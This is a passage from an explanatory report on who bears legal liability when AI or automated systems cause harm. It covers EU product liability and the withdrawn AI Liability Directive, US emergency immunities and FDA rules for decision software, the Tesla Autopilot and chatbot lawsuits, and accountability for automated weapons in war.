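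The delay also weakens Elena's case against the manufacturer. She can ask a court to presume a defect if the program broke a mandatory safety rule, but in early 2027 the AI Act's high-risk duties won't yet be mandatory. She would have to show that the program broke another rule, such as one for medical devices.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive doesn't help Elena sue a hospital that merely used the program carelessly. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped by letting courts order users of high-risk AI, as well as manufacturers, to disclose evidence. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault led to what the AI did. For example, if Elena had proved that the hospital ignored the instructions for supervising the program, she might not have had to prove how that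 failure produced the bad advice.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal, and published the formal withdrawal on 6 October. According to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), published by EAPIL, an association of private international lawyers, the stated reason was that no agreement was in sight. The Commission said it would consider a new proposal or a different approach.

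The proposal never became law, so patients lost only a possible future right. They can still sue for negligence under national rules, and the new product rules ease some of the same problems with proving a claim against a manufacturer. The loss is greater for people with no physical injury. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives the example of a job applicant whom AI discriminates against. Under the Product Liability Directive, neither discrimination nor a purely financial loss is enough for a claim. If a European government used a model like Togo's and wrongly left a family out of a cash programme, the family would have to rely on other laws.

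### American immunities

In a declared emergency, American law can block a claim that would otherwise succeed. The PREP Act of 2005 protects manufacturers, distributors, planners and clinicians from most lawsuits over "covered countermeasures", such as authorised vaccines and ventilators. The main exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The federal government activated this protection for COVID-19 in March 2020 and later extended it to the end of 2029.

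Triage software could itself qualify as a countermeasure if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised it as a device for use against the disease. But a hospital that allocated ventilators by algorithm might not need the software to qualify, because the ventilators are already covered. The government stated in December 2020 that refusing a scarce countermeasure to one person to give it to another can fall within the immunity. A hospital could therefore have a defence even if its software applied the rationing rule wrongly.

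The software's supplier might also be protected, because the Act's definition of a planner includes people who supply technical or scientific advice to a programme that distributes countermeasures. This is an inference from the definition, which a court might read more narrowly.

A federal fund compensates some people whom a countermeasure seriously injures. A patient who died for lack of a ventilator would probably not qualify, because the ventilator didn't injure her. If the staff had followed the rule in good faith, her family might find no one to blame or sue.

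Some states added their own protections. In April 2020 New York gave healthcare facilities and professionals immunity for care they provided in good faith during the emergency, except in cases such as gross negligence. A software company would have struggled to qualify as either. New York repealed the law a year later.

Immunity makes sense for a doctor who must act before the evidence is available, but it is harder to justify for a company that had months to test a formula it planned to sell to hundreds of hospitals. The threat of lawsuits gives the company a reason to test. Elena could still sue in the United States, because her illness was unrelated to a declared emergency.

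### How the FDA regulates decision software

Under a 2016 law, some medical decision software isn't a device, so the FDA doesn't regulate it. To be exempt, the software must give information or recommendations to a health professional and must not analyse medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

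The last condition is hard to meet in an emergency, because a nurse with 30 patients and a few seconds for each can't review much. For a similar reason, the FDA's 2022 guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as a medical device. In January 2026 the agency relaxed other parts of its guidance. For instance, it said it wouldn't enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

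Software that advises patients directly can't use the exemption. It may still avoid regulation if its developer doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment, or if the FDA considers the risk too low to regulate. A company can thus reduce its regulatory burden by describing its chatbot as a source of general information, even if many people use it to decide whether to go to hospital.

FDA clearance, the agency's most common route to market for medical devices, compares a new device with an existing one. The Supreme Court decided in 1996 that clearance generally leaves patients free to sue under state law. In 2008 it decided that federal law blocks most such claims over the small number of devices that go through full approval.

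### Two lawsuits

Two recent American cases show how courts handle harm from automated systems when somebody is in danger, though neither involved medical triage or dispatch.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided a case about a Tesla that had hit a parked car in 2019, killing a woman and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver had turned on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for his phone. The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million to punish the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

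The researchers who ran the experiment on shared control of cars worried that juries would underreact to faulty automation. One verdict can't show how juries usually behave, but this jury did not underreact to Tesla's role, even though it blamed the driver more.

In the other case, the mother of a boy who had died by suicide sued Google and Character Technologies, the developer of a chatbot he had used. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to go ahead. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused his death. The ruling may still help patients such as Elena, because American courts have often doubted whether software counts as a product.

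### Liability in war

A civilian injured by an automated weapon usually can't sue as Elena could, because international law gives most such claims to states. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when software chose the target. The claimant must still show that the attack broke a rule, such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. There may have been no breach if the attackers took every feasible precaution and reasonably relied on evidence that turned out to be wrong.

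When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the victims sued the US government and the companies behind the ship's combat system. An American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, because the law bars lawsuits over combat activities. Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

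Individuals can also face criminal charges. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, command responsibility has three main conditions. Forces under the commander's effective control must have committed a crime. He must have known about it, or should have known in the circumstances. And he must have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or to have the offenders investigated.

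These conditions assume that a human subordinate committed a crime. If a program wrongly marks a civilian as a fighter and an officer honestly believes it, the officer probably lacks the intent that the relevant war crimes require. The commander then can't be convicted under international law for a subordinate's crime, even if he should have known that the program was unreliable and most people would blame him. He could still be guilty in his own right if he ordered attacks knowing that they would hit civilians, and some countries' military law punishes carelessness.

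Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. In 2019 the parties to a treaty on conventional weapons endorsed a non-binding principle that accountability can't pass to machines. They later asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference scheduled for November 2026. The group's mandate doesn't commit anyone to a treaty, and the group works by consensus, so one country can block a result that nearly all the others want. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons and three voted against it, including Russia, which also takes part in the consensus talks.
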